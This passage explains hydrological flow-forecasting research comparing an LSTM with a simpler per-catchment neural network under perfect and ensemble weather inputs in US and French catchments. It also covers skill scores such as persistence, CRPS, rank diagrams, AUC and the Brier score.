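Here y₀ is the value observed at issue time. If a model has an NSE of 0.92 and persistence has one of 0.90, the model's persistence score is only 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2. Sharma and colleagues also tried a variant that holds the latest departure from the seasonal average constant instead of the latest value.

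At long leads the long-run average is the harder one to beat, so a useful model has to beat both benchmarks at the lead being tested. For an ensemble, a fair version of the long-run average is the set of values observed on the same date in other years.

### The LSTM's lost advantage

Saint-Fleur and colleagues tested whether a ranking of models made with observed weather still holds when the weather inputs are uncertain. They compared an LSTM, trained jointly on many catchments, with a *multilayer perceptron*, a simpler network without a memory, which they trained separately for each catchment and lead time. The perceptron received 30 days of past weather, the weather of the forecast period and the last 10 days of observed flow. The LSTM received no observed flow. They trained all the models on observed weather.

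With perfect weather inputs in 531 American catchments, the simpler network predicted flow better than the LSTM one day ahead, with an NSE of 0.80 against 0.74. By the persistence score, the LSTM was worse at that lead than repeating the latest flow in about a fifth of the catchments. At longer leads, recent flow is less useful for prediction, and the LSTM did better than the simpler network.

They then repeated the comparison with two ensembles in 56 catchments, chosen to span the range of LSTM accuracy. One was the climatological ensemble, made of weather from other years, and the other used 32-member reforecasts from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. With these ensembles, the LSTM no longer had an advantage beyond two days.

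| Test | More accurate at one day | More accurate at longer leads |
|---|---|---|
| US, perfect weather | Simpler network | LSTM |
| US, ensembles | Simpler network | No advantage for the LSTM beyond two days |
| France, perfect weather | Simpler network | Simpler network, up to five days |
| France, ensembles | Simpler network | Simpler network, except with reforecasts beyond four days |

This fits the example of models A and B, because converting rain into flow more accurately improves a forecast less when the rain is uncertain. But the American comparison changed the number of catchments, the dates and the score along with the weather. Scoring the perfect-weather forecasts by CRPS for the same 56 catchments and dates would isolate the effect of the weather.

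The result is also weak evidence that an LSTM is the wrong kind of network, because recent flow helps a model whatever its design. In an earlier study that Saint-Fleur and colleagues quote, adding recent flow raised an LSTM's one-day NSE from 0.80 to 0.88. In their own test, a simpler network that also received the LSTM's forecast scored 0.83 with perfect weather inputs, higher than either model alone.

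### Spread that was too small

Saint-Fleur and colleagues conclude from *rank diagrams* that the LSTM's ensembles were unreliable. A rank diagram shows how often the observation falls in each place among the sorted ensemble members. It is flat for a reliable ensemble and U-shaped for one that is too narrow, because too many observations fall at or beyond the extremes.

The weather from other years gave a nearly flat diagram for rain, but the diagram for the LSTM's flow forecasts was still slightly uneven. The paper's summary attributes this to too little spread. However, the LSTM's spread-to-error ratio was similar to that of the other models, so the body of the paper describes the fault as more complex than a lack of spread.

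Part of the problem may be how the study represented the model's own error. It trained the LSTM from 8 random starts and the simpler network from 20. This captures differences between training runs but leaves out errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by rain that the gauges missed. Adding past errors, as in the second step of the procedure, would include these shared errors.

The American reforecasts for 1989–1991 were weak. The range of rainfall they predicted was too narrow, which made the range of flows forecast by every model too narrow as well. Beyond three days, flow forecasts based on them did not consistently beat a forecast made from the flows observed on the same date in other years. Saint-Fleur and colleagues did not correct the reforecasts' biases, so the test probably understates what a forecaster could have done with them.

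The reforecasts still contained useful information about floods. For high flows three and seven days ahead, the *area under the curve* (AUC) was higher with the reforecasts than with weather from other years. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flood day received a higher flood probability than a randomly chosen day without a flood. However, the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 otherwise), was worse with the reforecasts.

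The AUC and the Brier score can disagree because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving every probability, for example, changes the Brier score but not the AUC. If the order is good but the probabilities are poor, a statistical correction could help.

Saint-Fleur and colleagues treat a Brier score of 0.25 as the mark of a forecast without skill, because a forecaster who always states 50% gets that score. This test is too easy for rare events. If a flow occurs on 10% of days, a forecaster who always states 10% scores 0.09. Their comparison with flows from other years is more demanding.

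### Newer forecasts in France

To check the results with better weather forecasts, Saint-Fleur and colleagues trained a new LSTM and new, simpler networks on 338 French catchments and tested them on 2018–2021. They used ECMWF's archived forecasts (50 members), its reforecasts (10 members), and weather from the same dates in 29 other years. Both ECMWF products gave better flow forecasts than weather from other years, especially beyond two days, and were clearly better at identifying high flows a week ahead.

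The simpler network already outperformed the LSTM with perfect weather inputs at leads of up to five days, so the American reversal did not occur in France. French rivers in the sample respond more slowly, which makes recent flow useful for longer. With ensembles, the simpler network had the lower average CRPS at all leads with all three kinds of weather input, except with reforecasts more than four days ahead.

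The archived forecasts and reforecasts cover different dates, so the study can't show whether the difference in ensemble size mattered.

The French ensembles were unreliable too. In nearly every combination of model and weather, too many observed flows fell outside the middle 80% of the ensemble, and the LSTM had more misses than the simpler network. Saint-Fleur and colleagues suggest correcting the ensembles statistically and training future models directly on ensemble scores.

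The French ranking is provisional until someone makes that correction. In Hungary, correcting the solar ensembles cut the CRPS by 11 to 15%, and the gain varied between plants. If the LSTM's ensembles have more correctable error than the simpler network's, correcting both could narrow the gap or reverse it.
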